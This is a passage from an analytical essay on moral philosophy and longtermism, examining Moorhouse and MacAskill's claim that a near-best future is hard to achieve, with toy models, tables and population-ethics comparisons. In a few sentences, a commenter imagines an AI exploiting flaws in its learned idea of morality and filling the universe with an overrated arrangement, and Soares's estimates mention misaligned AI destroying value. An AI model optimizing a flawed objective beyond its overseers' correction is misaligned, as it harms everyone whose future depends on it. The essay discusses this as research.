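They first reply that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women. These practices came from people's moral beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, and often nobody at the time found them obviously wrong. The present may be similar. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People who don't care about animals usually point to other possible moral catastrophes, such as the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases or the more than 70 million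 abortions a year.

This shows that people can live comfortably alongside something terrible. It is weaker evidence about common-sense utopia. Most of the historical wrongs had victims who suffered, but the utopia by definition contains very little suffering, so its faults would have to be less familiar.

One possible fault is the treatment of digital beings. Suppose people own them as they now own software, and the beings are happy and enjoy their work. A hedonist would object only if the beings could have been much happier. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to own a being with moral status would see slavery on an enormous scale. Someone who is sure that computers can't have moral status would see no problem. Giving digital beings full rights isn't a safe alternative, because they could soon hold most of the votes. For a person who thinks human values are especially important, that could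 mean losing almost everything worthwhile. A total utilitarian wouldn't mind as long as the new majority produced at least as much wellbeing.

A civilization could also adopt the wrong account of wellbeing. Filling the galaxies with hedonium would be ideal for a hedonist but a disaster on most objective-list views. If people instead chose lives of friendship, art and achievement, a hedonist would see a huge waste of resources that could have supported more bliss. People might also redesign their own desires, or their children's, so that mediocre circumstances satisfied them completely. They would never complain, and their lives would be excellent on a simple preference-satisfaction view, but on the other two accounts they could be missing most of what life can offer.

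Views about diversity conflict just as sharply. Suppose a civilization works out which life is best and runs a trillion identical copies of it. This is the right choice if the value of each life adds to the total, but if variety matters in itself, the copies may add very little, and the civilization would then miss nearly all the value it could have created. Encouraging every way of life would avoid that loss, but on the additive view it would use resources on lives that are worse than the best one. It could also leave some people with short, natural lives while others live for ages with enhanced minds, which might be a catastrophe if inequality is bad in itself.

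A bad allocation of space may be the hardest of these mistakes to reverse, because the first wave of settlement could claim almost all the resources that will ever be available. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a few people could end up with most of the universe, which anyone who values moral diversity would consider terrible. If everyone alive gets an equal share and trade is limited, many shares will go to people who have no use for them, and a total utilitarian would regard the unused galaxies as a huge loss. Some environmentalists and people who give priority to preventing suffering would prefer to keep most of the universe as a nature preserve, which a total utilitarian would consider the worst of the three allocations. On a person-affecting view, the choice matters little as long as existing people have enough.

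Moorhouse and MacAskill list other ways a society could fall short of the best future. It might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, tolerate too much suffering for the sake of autonomy, or lock in its values before thinking about them carefully. It might also mishandle the ethics of infinite value, or fail to cooperate with distant civilizations it can never contact.

It might also care too little about later generations. In an example from MacAskill's series, a society gives each year after 2100 a weight 2% lower than the year before. It can gain one unit of value next year by giving up half a unit in every year from 2250 onwards, for about a million years. The discounted losses come to about 1.2 units, so the society would narrowly refuse, although the example is supposed to show that it would accept. If the losses began in 2300, they would come to about 0.4 units after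 discounting, and the society would give up almost 500,000 undiscounted units to gain one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. But their list of possible failures combines objections from many views, and no single view supports all of them. A hedonist doesn't need diversity for its own sake, and a person-affecting view gives little weight to distant galaxies. So whichever view is correct, a society has fewer ways to fail than the list suggests, although it may still follow the wrong view.

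### Multiplying the factors

To explain how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value might be the product of several roughly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity:

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

A footnote in MacAskill's series gives the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one score is 0.03.

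In the toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each has an average of a half, so the expected value of the future is (1/2)^N. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. About three quarters of futures are then worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

Moorhouse and MacAskill treat 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future in this model, so a mostly-great future has to reach 0.24. The chance that the product of five such factors is at least v is

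P(V ≥ v) = 1 − v × (1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), where t = −ln(v)

For v = 0.24, t is 1.43 and the chance is about 1.5%.

Elsewhere they define the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64 in this model. A mostly-great future then has to reach 0.32, and only 0.6% of futures do. They suggest calling a moral view "fussy" if it counts fewer than about 1% of futures as mostly great, assuming that people make no more effort than today to bring about the best outcomes. The choice of percentile therefore determines whether the view in this model counts as fussy.

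They compare the model to individual lives. Someone with good relationships, an interesting job and plenty of money, but severe depression, may have a level of wellbeing closer to the median than to the best lives. That is plausible, but multiplying the factors has the much stronger implication that if any factor is zero, the whole future is worth zero, the same as extinction. Few people would say that a universe of happy, free clones is no better than extinction, even if they think diversity is very important.

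Other ways of combining the factors give very different results. The table keeps five factors and uses the 99.99th percentile throughout.

| How the factors determine value | Best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| They multiply and are independent | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| The lowest factor sets the value | 0.84 | 7% |
| They multiply, and none can fall below 0.5 | 0.81 | 8% |
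| They multiply and are perfectly correlated | 1.00 | 13% |
| Their average sets the value | 0.92 | 62% |
| The highest factor sets the value | 1.00 | 97% |

If the five factors were perfectly correlated, they would always have the same value, and a future would be mostly great whenever that value was above 0.87. Some positive correlation seems likely, because a society that thinks carefully about digital beings will probably think carefully about space too. But the correlation must be less than perfect, and some factors may conflict, as freedom and equality sometimes do.

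If value is the average of the five factors, complete failure on one lowers the total by at most a fifth, and most futures are mostly great. If any one good can fully substitute for the others, so that only the highest factor counts, a future falls short only when all five are below about a half. Some goods probably substitute for each other to a degree. For example, a civilization with less art might make up for it with deeper friendships.

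Multiplying the factors gives a future an even lower value than scoring it by its worst factor alone. Five factors of 0.7 have a product of 0.17, about a quarter of the best feasible value, although none of them is a disaster. A future with five equal factors needs about 0.8 on each to be mostly great. Many futures in the model therefore fail because of several moderate shortcomings, without any single fatal mistake.

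The result also depends on the number of factors. The share of futures that are mostly great falls from 16% with two factors to 0.08% with ten. The model doesn't determine the right number, and anyone could raise it by splitting wellbeing into pleasure, knowledge and friendship. The model therefore illustrates how value could be fragile, but can't be used to estimate the degree of fragility.

### When a few uses of resources are far better than the rest

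A society that avoided all these mistakes might still use its resources in ways that are merely good. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution across different uses. Wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes are all distributed this way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the same is true of experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. If the bliss lasted five seconds, each second would be worth about 60 million seconds of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men were exaggerating. But Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and other kinds of mind might be capable of far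 better experiences.

If each region of the universe adds its own value independently, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value for the resources it uses. The best future would contain as many copies of that arrangement as possible. It might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If hardly any other arrangement is even half as efficient, a civilization that chooses something else will miss most of the available value.

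How much it misses depends on how value is distributed across possible uses. For a million possible uses, the next table shows how much of the best one's value is achieved by a typical use and by a use better than 99.9% of the alternatives.

| Distribution of value per unit of resources | Typical use | Better than 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 15% of the mean | 58% | 85% |
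| Lognormal (the logarithm has a bell curve with standard deviation 1) | 0.9% | 19% |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 0.1% | 3% |

If the distribution of value has a thin tail, nearly any sensible use of resources comes close to the best one, but with the fat tails in the table, even an exceptionally good use falls far short of it.

The evidence that the tail is fat is mixed. Wealth grows by compounding, and papers attract citations partly because they already have many. Neither process has an obvious counterpart in what makes an experience good. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that if the value of a use is the product of many qualities, its distribution will be fat-tailed. In the five-factor model, for instance, the best feasible future is nearly 70 times as good as the median one. But this argument assumes that the qualities multiply, so it can't independently confirm the product model.

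They add that anyone unsure whether the tail is fat should expect a fat-tailed distribution. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use is twice as good as an ordinary one and a 10% chance that it is 10,000 times as good. The best use is then about 1,000 times as good in expectation (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10,000), so the ordinary use is worth about 0.1% of it. This assumes that the ordinary use has the same value in both cases, which is reasonable if the uncertainty is about what minds can experience. If the uncertainty is about which moral theory is true, the theories may not share a unit of value. If we instead set the value of the best use at 1 on each theory, the ordinary use has an expected value of about 0.45.

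A fat tail among all *possible* uses also matters less if people choose well. The argument works only if the uses that future people would seriously consider differ greatly in value, and its strength depends on whether anyone deliberately looks for the best one.

### Small errors and missing values

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts that imperfect values must lead to a worthless future. In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), she notes that the usual examples of such futures leave out an entire value, such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces produces imperfect ones, but they usually look like faces. She expects a system that learned about human flourishing from examples to come much closer to human values than a person who tried to write them down. She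 suggests that even a written description might be quite close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

A small example supports her distinction. Suppose a civilization spends a share x of its resources on pleasure and the rest on friendship, and the result has value √(x(1 − x)). An equal split is best. A civilization that spends 60% on pleasure achieves 98% of the best value, and one that spends 90% achieves 60%. The future stops being mostly great only when pleasure takes more than about 93%, and it becomes worthless only when friendship gets nothing. So even when the values of goods are multiplied together, getting their relative importance slightly wrong can lose very little value.

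Small errors may grow, however. A commenter on the post argued that an AI trying to maximize its learned idea of morality would find flaws in that idea and exploit them. It might judge ordinary human lives accurately but badly overrate some strange arrangement of matter that none of its training examples covered. If it filled the universe with that arrangement, almost all of the future's value would depend on an error that had never mattered before. Fat tails increase the danger because the search for enormously valuable outcomes leads away from familiar cases.

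Grace also questions whether the errors would be permanent. Companies, politicians and individuals already push the world away from broadly shared values, while laws and social pressure push back. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends largely on whether people can correct its values faster than its power grows. She thinks that by the time AI makes most decisions, people might well recognize the future it creates as "a wondrous utopia", though not the best one they could have imagined after thousands of years of careful thought.

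Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a future can be wonderful in absolute terms and still score very low on their scale. If common-sense utopia lasted a billion years and each person lived for a century, 10¹⁸ people would have wonderfully happy lives, ten million times as many as have ever lived. The score is low because so much more could have existed. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If value grows in proportion to resources, this discovery lowered the estimate of the utopia's share of the best achievable value by a similar factor, even though the lives in it would be just as good.

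Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that something like the hedonic treadmill makes the best futures seem closer than they are. Once people had settled into a utopia, they might see much room for improvement. But they might also have forgotten how good their lives were, so their dissatisfaction would be poor evidence of how much better things could be.

A low score matters when people can still influence which future they get. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative figure for a theory without a ceiling, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future. Raising the value of the future by 0.001 on the same scale would then add ten times as much value as the whole utopia.

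## Does value keep rising with resources, or does it level off?

If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses, common-sense utopia is worth at most 0.0001 of the best future. If value has a low ceiling, the same society might be worth 0.8. Its people are equally happy in both cases, and the only difference is how much value the unused galaxies could have added.

Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral theories by how the greatest achievable value changes with resources. Doubling the resources doubles the value on a *linear* view, more than doubles it on a *superlinear* view, and less than doubles it on a *sublinear* view. Some sublinear views are *bounded*, meaning value can never pass a fixed ceiling. Others are unbounded, like a logarithm, which grows more and more slowly but has no ceiling.

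On a linear view, each region of the universe adds its own value whatever happens elsewhere. An ideal society confined to the Milky Way is therefore worth one 20-billionth as much as the best future, assuming nobody else would put the other galaxies to very good use.

Few people defend superlinear views, on which the last galaxies settled are worth more than the first. Such views imply that a civilization should accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. The main dispute is between linear views and views on which value levels off.

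### A curve with a ceiling

Let x be the amount of welfare in a future, measured in units of common-sense utopia, so that the utopia itself has x = 1. A simple function with a ceiling is

v(x) = x / (x + h)

The value approaches 1 but never reaches it, and h is the amount of welfare at which the value is 0.5. If h is 0.25, the utopia has a value of 0.8.

The ten-billion-per-star future has 2 × 10²⁰ times as many people as the utopia, and I assume they are equally happy. In the Pretty Good future, each star's 10²⁶ watts could run minds at 20 watts each, giving 10³⁵ times the utopia's population. I assume each of these people is half as well off as someone in the utopia. I also assume that the best future produces 100 times as much welfare as the Pretty Good future from the same energy, and that all four futures last equally long.

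| Future | Welfare (x) | Linear | Logarithmic | Ceiling, h = 10¹⁰ | Ceiling, h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 2 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.008 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.8 |
| Ten billion per star | 2 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.55 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Pretty Good | 5 × 10³⁴ | 0.01 | 0.95 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Best | 5 × 10³⁶ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the lowest ceiling on value, all three acceptable futures are at least mostly great, and wasting resources hardly matters. A civilization that got only a billionth of the possible welfare out of every galaxy would still come very close to the ceiling, whereas on the linear view it would lose almost all the possible value.

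Even with a ceiling on value, common-sense utopia can be worth far less than the best future. When h is 10¹⁰, which is the welfare of one Milky Way with ten billion people around each star, the utopia is worth about a ten-billionth of the best future. When h is 10⁴⁰, the ceiling is so far beyond humanity's reach that the values match the linear column. The utopia does well only if a single solar system can produce most of the value the ceiling allows.

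Moorhouse and MacAskill leave out views that are sublinear but unbounded, because they think these views share most of the problems of both bounded and linear ones. They also think such views are fussier than bounded ones. But a view of this kind can still be fairly relaxed. In the logarithmic column, which uses log(1 + x), the ten-billion-per-star future counts as mostly great. This result depends on the unit, though. If x counts single lives at utopian happiness instead of whole utopias, the value of common-sense utopia rises from 0.008 to 0.23.

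### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill say the most natural bounded view caps the total value of everything that exists. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, so there are probably a vast number of alien civilizations. Humanity can therefore change the total only slightly, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost a straight line. They conclude that such a view is linear in practice.

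The function above shows how this happens. If the rest of the universe already contains B units of welfare, humanity adds

v(B + x) − v(B) = [h / (B + h)] × x / (x + h + B)

The first bracket is the same for every human future, so it drops out when we compare them. This leaves the original function with h replaced by h + B. With h at 0.25, one alien society as good as common-sense utopia lowers the human utopia's share of the best future from 0.8 to 0.44. Ten of them lower it to 0.09, and a million lower it to about a millionth.

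Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, reach a similar result for many theories on which a world's value is not a simple sum. One example is average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing. They prove that, as the population unaffected by a choice grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level view whose threshold is that population's average wellbeing.

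A population of 100 people with a wellbeing of 50 each has a higher average than one of 10,000 people with a wellbeing of 2 each. But if another 10,000 people with a wellbeing of 1 each exist whichever population we choose, the overall averages become about 1.49 and 1.5, so choosing the larger population gives the higher average.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be big enough for this to matter, so arguments from astronomical scale could work even for people who reject adding up value. The roughly 100 billion humans who have already lived would be far too small a background for a choice involving 10⁴⁶ minds, so the argument would need a very large number of aliens in that case.

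It also depends on the shape of the curve. Consider a different function with a ceiling:

v(x) = 1 − 5⁻ˣ

This curve also gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, but here each extra unit of welfare closes four fifths of the remaining distance to the ceiling, whatever the starting point. Aliens therefore reduce the value of every human future by the same factor, and the utopia is still worth 0.8 of the best one. A short stretch of this curve is also nearly straight, but humanity could add enough welfare for the bend to matter.

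This way of avoiding the problem has a serious drawback, because anyone who applied the function to all welfare would care about little except preventing futures in which suffering predominates. A future with one more unit of suffering than happiness has a value of −4, and one with ten more units has a value of nearly −10 million.

### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

A view can also avoid making value linear in resources by ignoring the aliens and capping the difference humanity makes. Such views can conflict with stochastic dominance, because they can rank one prospect below another even when the first gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value. They also need a way to combine good things, such as happy lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering.

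With *separate aggregation*, one applies the function to the goods and the bads independently and then subtracts. With *joint aggregation*, one subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the function to the balance. For g units of goods and b units of bads,

separate value = v(g) − v(b)

joint value = v(g − b)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of goods and 1 of bads with one that has 5 units of goods and no bads. When h is 0.25, separate aggregation gives the first future a value of 0.18 and the second 0.95. Joint aggregation gives them 0.97 and 0.95, so the first future now ranks higher.

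Separate aggregation makes a vast civilization extremely vulnerable to small amounts of suffering. Suppose it fills 10²² star systems, and one of them is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The goods contribute almost exactly 1 and the bads take away 0.8, leaving 0.2. With ten such systems, only 0.02 remains. One part in 10²² is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. For comparison, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the world's wealth at $400 trillion, and the same share of that is about four millionths of a cent. (Their own figure, less than a ten-millionth of a cent, is too low.)

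If the ceiling were raised for both goods and bads, with h at 10¹⁰, a few terrible star systems would barely reduce a future's value, but common-sense utopia would again be worth only a ten-billionth of the best future.

Joint aggregation is much more easygoing. If 51% of a civilization's galaxies flourish and the other 49% are as bad as those are good, the net balance is still enormous, so the civilization counts as nearly perfect, a conclusion many people would find monstrous.

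Moorhouse and MacAskill object to a related feature, which they call scale tipping. If a million galaxies of goods were exactly offset by bads, the future would be no better than extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would raise its value from zero to 0.8, although the change affects only about one part in 10¹⁷ of the future. Real futures would almost never be so finely balanced, so the jump has little practical importance. The 51% case is more troubling because it doesn't depend on a coincidence.

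Both kinds of aggregation also raise the question of whether disvalue has a limit. If it does, a world with 100 units of bads and no goods has a value of −0.9975, and no amount of further suffering can lower that by more than 0.0025. With separate aggregation, adding about 63 million people as happy as those in common-sense utopia would make up for unlimited extra suffering. With joint aggregation, a coin toss between unlimited extra suffering and just enough goods to bring the balance to zero would be worth taking, because it would raise the expected value to about −0.5.

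If disvalue has no limit, these results no longer follow, but extinction starts to look better than survival. In one of the essay's examples, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, so a 0.01% chance of the worst would cancel out a near-certainty of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that extinction might still be worse on such a view if aliens would then settle this part of space and probably do worse than humans.

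### How population ethics changes the gap

The calculations so far start from total welfare. Other views in population ethics change the inputs, sometimes more than a ceiling would. The next table uses the same four futures, with no ceiling on total value. A person in common-sense utopia has a wellbeing of 1, a person in the Pretty Good future 0.5, and a mind in the best future 50.

| View | Common-sense utopia | Ten billion per star | Pretty Good |
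|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2 × 10⁻³⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.01 |
| Critical level of 0.6 | 8 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | −0.002 |
| Variable value, with numbers no longer mattering | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A critical level leaves the gap between common-sense utopia and the best future about as wide as before. It has a much larger effect on the Pretty Good future, where each life falls just short of the threshold and 10⁴⁶ small shortfalls add up to a future worse than extinction. With a lower threshold of 0.4, the same future is worth about 0.002. A modest disagreement about which lives are good enough can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a universe of fairly happy people is better than extinction.

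On a variable-value view, if a hundred billion people are enough that adding more makes no difference, the futures differ in value only by their average wellbeing, and common-sense utopia is better than the Pretty Good future. How far the utopia falls short of the best future then depends entirely on how good a life can get. If the best life were only 1.25 times as good as a utopian one, the utopia would be worth 0.8 times as much as the best future. But a civilization trying to maximize average wellbeing could concentrate its resources in fewer and larger minds, which might push the best life far above 50.

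On a person-affecting view that considers only people alive now, the unused galaxies matter if those people could benefit from them. Dividing 20 billion galaxies among eight billion people would give each person 2.5 galaxies. That is about 2.5 × 10²² times each inhabitant's share of the solar system in common-sense utopia, or 22.4 tenfold increases.

Suppose everyone alive today would live to enjoy either future. If each tenfold increase in resources adds 1% of the value of a utopian life, the utopia is worth 0.82 of the best future. If each adds 10%, it is worth 0.31. If a person's wellbeing could grow in direct proportion to their resources, as it could for Yudkowsky's ever-growing minds, the utopia would again be worth almost nothing by comparison. Ignoring people who don't yet exist narrows the gap only if existing people would run out of ways to benefit from more resources.

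### Reasons to think value levels off

The value of diversity is one of the better arguments for a ceiling, but there are too many possible lives for a civilization to reach that ceiling soon. If an identical copy of a wonderful life adds nothing, value stops growing once there are no new lives left to create. A mind that stores 10¹⁴ bits has 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ possible states, vastly more than the 10⁵⁸ lives in Bostrom's largest estimate. A civilization could avoid exact copies by changing one childhood memory in each life.

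The argument therefore needs near-copies to add little as well. Suppose there are K importantly different kinds of life, and only the first life of each kind adds value. If n lives are spread randomly among them, they cover about

1 − e^(−n/K)

of the kinds. Common-sense utopia would contain 10¹⁸ lives if it lasted a billion years. It would cover practically every kind if K were 10¹², 63% of them if K were 10¹⁸, and a trillionth if K were 10³⁰. Nobody has a principled way of counting kinds of life, so the diversity argument can support almost any ceiling.

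One advantage of this curve is that, like 1 − 5⁻ˣ, it doesn't become linear in a large universe. This is because if aliens also live lives spread randomly among the same K kinds, they leave fewer new kinds for humanity, but common-sense utopia still covers the same share of what is left.

The argument is much less convincing for suffering. If someone is being tortured, running a second, identical copy of that person seems to make things worse. Anyone who thinks repetition reduces the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering has to assess the two separately. On that view, a few terrible places could spoil a vast civilization, and there would not even be a limit on how much value they could take away.

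A different argument starts from what most people want, which is health, friends, interesting things to do and a good life for their children. A few more galaxies would add little to any of these. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse describes someone who would be satisfied if their own part of the universe went well and the rest contained nothing morally repugnant. Another person's wishes might require so little of other groups that trade would secure them. He thinks such positions are less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

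If people's wishes are easily satisfied, each person can gain only so much from more resources, but value can still rise with the number of people. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a LessWrong summary of the essay, started from the modest idea that all sentient beings should get to do what they want and ended up with a universe packed with computers, on which each mind lives in its own fantasy world. To stop at common-sense utopia, one also has to believe that there is little reason to create more happy people once there are enough.

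Intuitions about gambles support that belief to some extent. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best-case future and otherwise leads to extinction within a few hundred years. The essay reports that its two authors' intuitions strongly favour the utopia. Taken at face value, this preference implies that the utopia is more than a tenth as valuable as the best-case future, which no linear view allows.

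They still conclude that the intuition is mistaken. It may reflect a reluctance to risk everyone's life, which is a reason not to take the gamble but is little evidence of how good the futures are. People are also bad at imagining 10⁴⁶ lives. But if intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, we should also be less confident in the intuition that every additional galaxy is worth as much as the last.

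### Is the classification fair to easygoing views?

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy and that easygoing ones occupy a narrow range of the possibilities. The size of that range is little evidence of whether easygoing views are true, because one could divide linear views into dozens of types, or merge them into one, without changing how likely they are to be true. The case against easygoing views has to rest on specific objections, such as scale tipping and the conflict with stochastic dominance.

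The classification also covers only theories that satisfy the axioms of expected utility, which excludes many person-affecting views. Someone who holds one of these views may find nothing important to regret in common-sense utopia, but the classification leaves out that judgement.

The objection to separate aggregation also applies only to enormous civilizations. With h at 0.25, a society the size of common-sense utopia could contain a tenth as much bad as good and still be mostly great. One part bad in 10²² becomes too much only when a civilization spreads across the universe.

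If some suffering is unavoidable, the best plan on this view may be to stay small. Suppose every civilization produces one unit of bads for every 10,000 units of goods. The ideal size is then about 25 common-sense utopias, which has a value of 0.98. A single utopia is worth 0.8, while a civilization that fills the universe is worth almost nothing. Whether the view is fussy therefore depends on both what has value and how likely humanity is to settle space.

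Linear views might not favour filling the reachable galaxies either. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that a total utilitarian might act as if they had traded away influence in this universe for influence in others with far more resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that utilitarians might also pursue infinite value, or bargain with distant civilizations or beings simulating our world. If any of these goals makes sense, the number of galaxies humanity settles would be a poor measure of how well the future goes, even for someone who thinks value never levels off.

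## If AGI is aligned, how likely is the best future rather than an acceptable one?

An aligned AI does what the people who direct it want, so the future it builds depends on their aims. They may pursue the best feasible future or settle for an acceptable one. Let h be the chance that a future with aligned AI is near-best and so worth about 1, and suppose that every other future has the acceptable value a. The earlier condition for near-best futures to supply more than half of the expected value then becomes

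h / (1 − h) > a

The required chance, h, varies enormously with the alternative and how it is valued. On a linear view, the ten-billion-per-star future is worth about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so almost any h is high enough. Against the Pretty Good future, worth about 0.01 on the earlier assumptions, h has to be about 1%. Against common-sense utopia, worth 0.8 on a view with a low ceiling, h has to be above 44%.

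### Soares's guesses

Soares assigned probabilities to his seven classes of outcome in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022). He did this for four situations:

- Humans solve every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want.
- Humans somehow never develop advanced AI or greatly enhanced intelligence.
- An alien species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and uses the reachable universe for its own goals.
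- Humans build superintelligence that doesn't aim at what they would ideally want.

He expects humans with aligned superintelligence to do drastically better than humans without it. Unaided humans might do drastically better than a random alien species, though he finds this harder to predict. He expects misaligned AI to do worst, turning the reachable universe into a wasteland without value.

He bases his figures for unaided humans on a 50% chance that aliens eventually overpower them, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does so, and a 20% chance that humans keep control of their part of the universe. In the first two cases, human values matter only if the conqueror happens to care about them. Even if humans keep control, he doubts that brains with fewer than ten slots of working memory could work out what the future should be like as well as minds that attend to millions of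 thoughts at once.

Soares bases his high estimate of the chance of meeting aliens on when humans appeared. If intelligent life were rare, it could have appeared at any point in cosmic history, but if it were common, expanding civilizations would soon claim all the resources, so new species would have to appear early. Humans appeared fairly early, perhaps within a billion years of the first opportunity, and Soares takes this as weak to moderate evidence that aliens are common. He guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Carlsmith thinks life is probably very rare and would not be surprised if no aliens were within reach. If Carlsmith is right, unaided humans are much more likely to keep control than Soares supposes.

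Soares calls his numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and publishes them only because words like "unlikely" would be even less informative. A more serious problem with using them to estimate h is that, as one reader objected, humans with aligned superintelligence do well by definition, since Soares assumes that they have already aimed it at what they would ideally want. An AI can be aligned in a weaker sense, by faithfully carrying out the wishes that its developers or their customers happen to have. Soares's optimism about aligned superintelligence applies to that case only if acting on ordinary wishes produces the same outcome as acting on ideal ones.

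A reply in the essay's discussion suggests that they do. It uses Yudkowsky's idea of *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The writer predicts that extrapolating one person's wishes would give the same result as extrapolating everyone's, because satisfying that person's selfish desires would take almost none of the universe's resources, and the person would want the rest to go to the welfare of other minds.

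### Would people come to agree?

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that agreement would come so easily. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they accept that people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Hardly any arrangement of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments like those in the essay raised his estimate to about 10%, and closer analysis then lowered it to 5–10%.

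Most people with power would aim at the best future only if they reached the correct moral view and wanted to act on it. They would need to care about doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would keep doing so even after learning that something else was better, doesn't have that motive.

People with very different moral views agree today that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could become large as they reflect more.

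Past moral progress is weak evidence too. Modern people judge history by modern values, so they will find progress whichever way values have moved. Where progress was real, it often happened because the victims of an injustice organized and protested. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which may cause much of today's disagreement. They could also find moral arguments that no human would have thought of. But Forethought points out that people choose their advisers. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and people may use AI the same way. People also may not act on what they expect ethical reflection to conclude. Someone who suspects that years of it would persuade them not to buy their partner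 a birthday present will probably still buy one.

Wealth might make people more generous, because someone who already has everything they want for themselves could devote nearly all of their remaining resources to even a weak wish to do good. The behaviour of today's billionaires gives little support to this idea. They own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would yield $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Selfish wishes can also keep growing, as when someone wants a thousand more blissful copies of themselves or a larger galactic monument than a rival has.

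The outlook also depends on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, as *moral realists* believe. Forethought thinks agreement is more likely if there are, because different people could discover the same truths. But the truth might seem bizarre to most people. If believing a moral claim automatically gives people some motivation to act on it, they may avoid learning claims that would require them to give up too much. If belief doesn't automatically motivate, people may accept the truth and ignore it, as some now accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

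If *anti-realism* is correct, there are no objective moral truths. On one common version, what is best depends on what each person would want after ideal reflection. People would then feel more drawn to the views they reached than they would under realism, but they would have less reason to reach the same ones. They would start with different intuitions and choose different ways of reflecting, for example by giving more or less weight to simplicity. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. If value has a fat tail, each might regard the other's ideal universe as almost worthless.

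Forethought thinks it more likely that hardly anyone would converge, or that many humans, aliens and AIs would, than that humans would converge only with each other. This challenges the prediction that one person's extrapolated wishes would match everyone's. Shared human preferences seem too vague to select one very precise target, while a moral truth or the nature of experience could lead many kinds of mind to the same one. The argument is weaker if the target is broad, as on an easygoing view, because preferences that humans share and aliens lack might then be specific enough.

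Forethought thinks there is more to gain in worlds where minds broadly converge than in worlds where nobody converges, even though seizing power may seem the only way to get a great future in the latter. If nobody converges, someone with a billionth of the world's power might multiply it a hundredfold, and so raise the value of the future, by their own standards, from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if they had all the power. With broad convergence and F at 10%, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one part in a hundred thousand adds the same amount, and Forethought thinks a dedicated person could reduce it by more.

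### How a minority could get most of the universe

People may not need to agree if they can trade. For example, most people might be almost completely satisfied with a wonderful Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians cares equally about every galaxy. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians get the other galaxies, both sides get nearly all they want.

To see how such a trade could work, suppose that 90% of every galaxy belongs to people who want a good life in the Milky Way and care little about anywhere else. Another 9% belongs to people who always want more resources but would use them for something worthless, such as monuments to themselves. The remaining 1% belongs to people who hold the correct moral view, which in this example is linear. If nobody trades, only that 1% produces much value, so the future is worth about 0.01.

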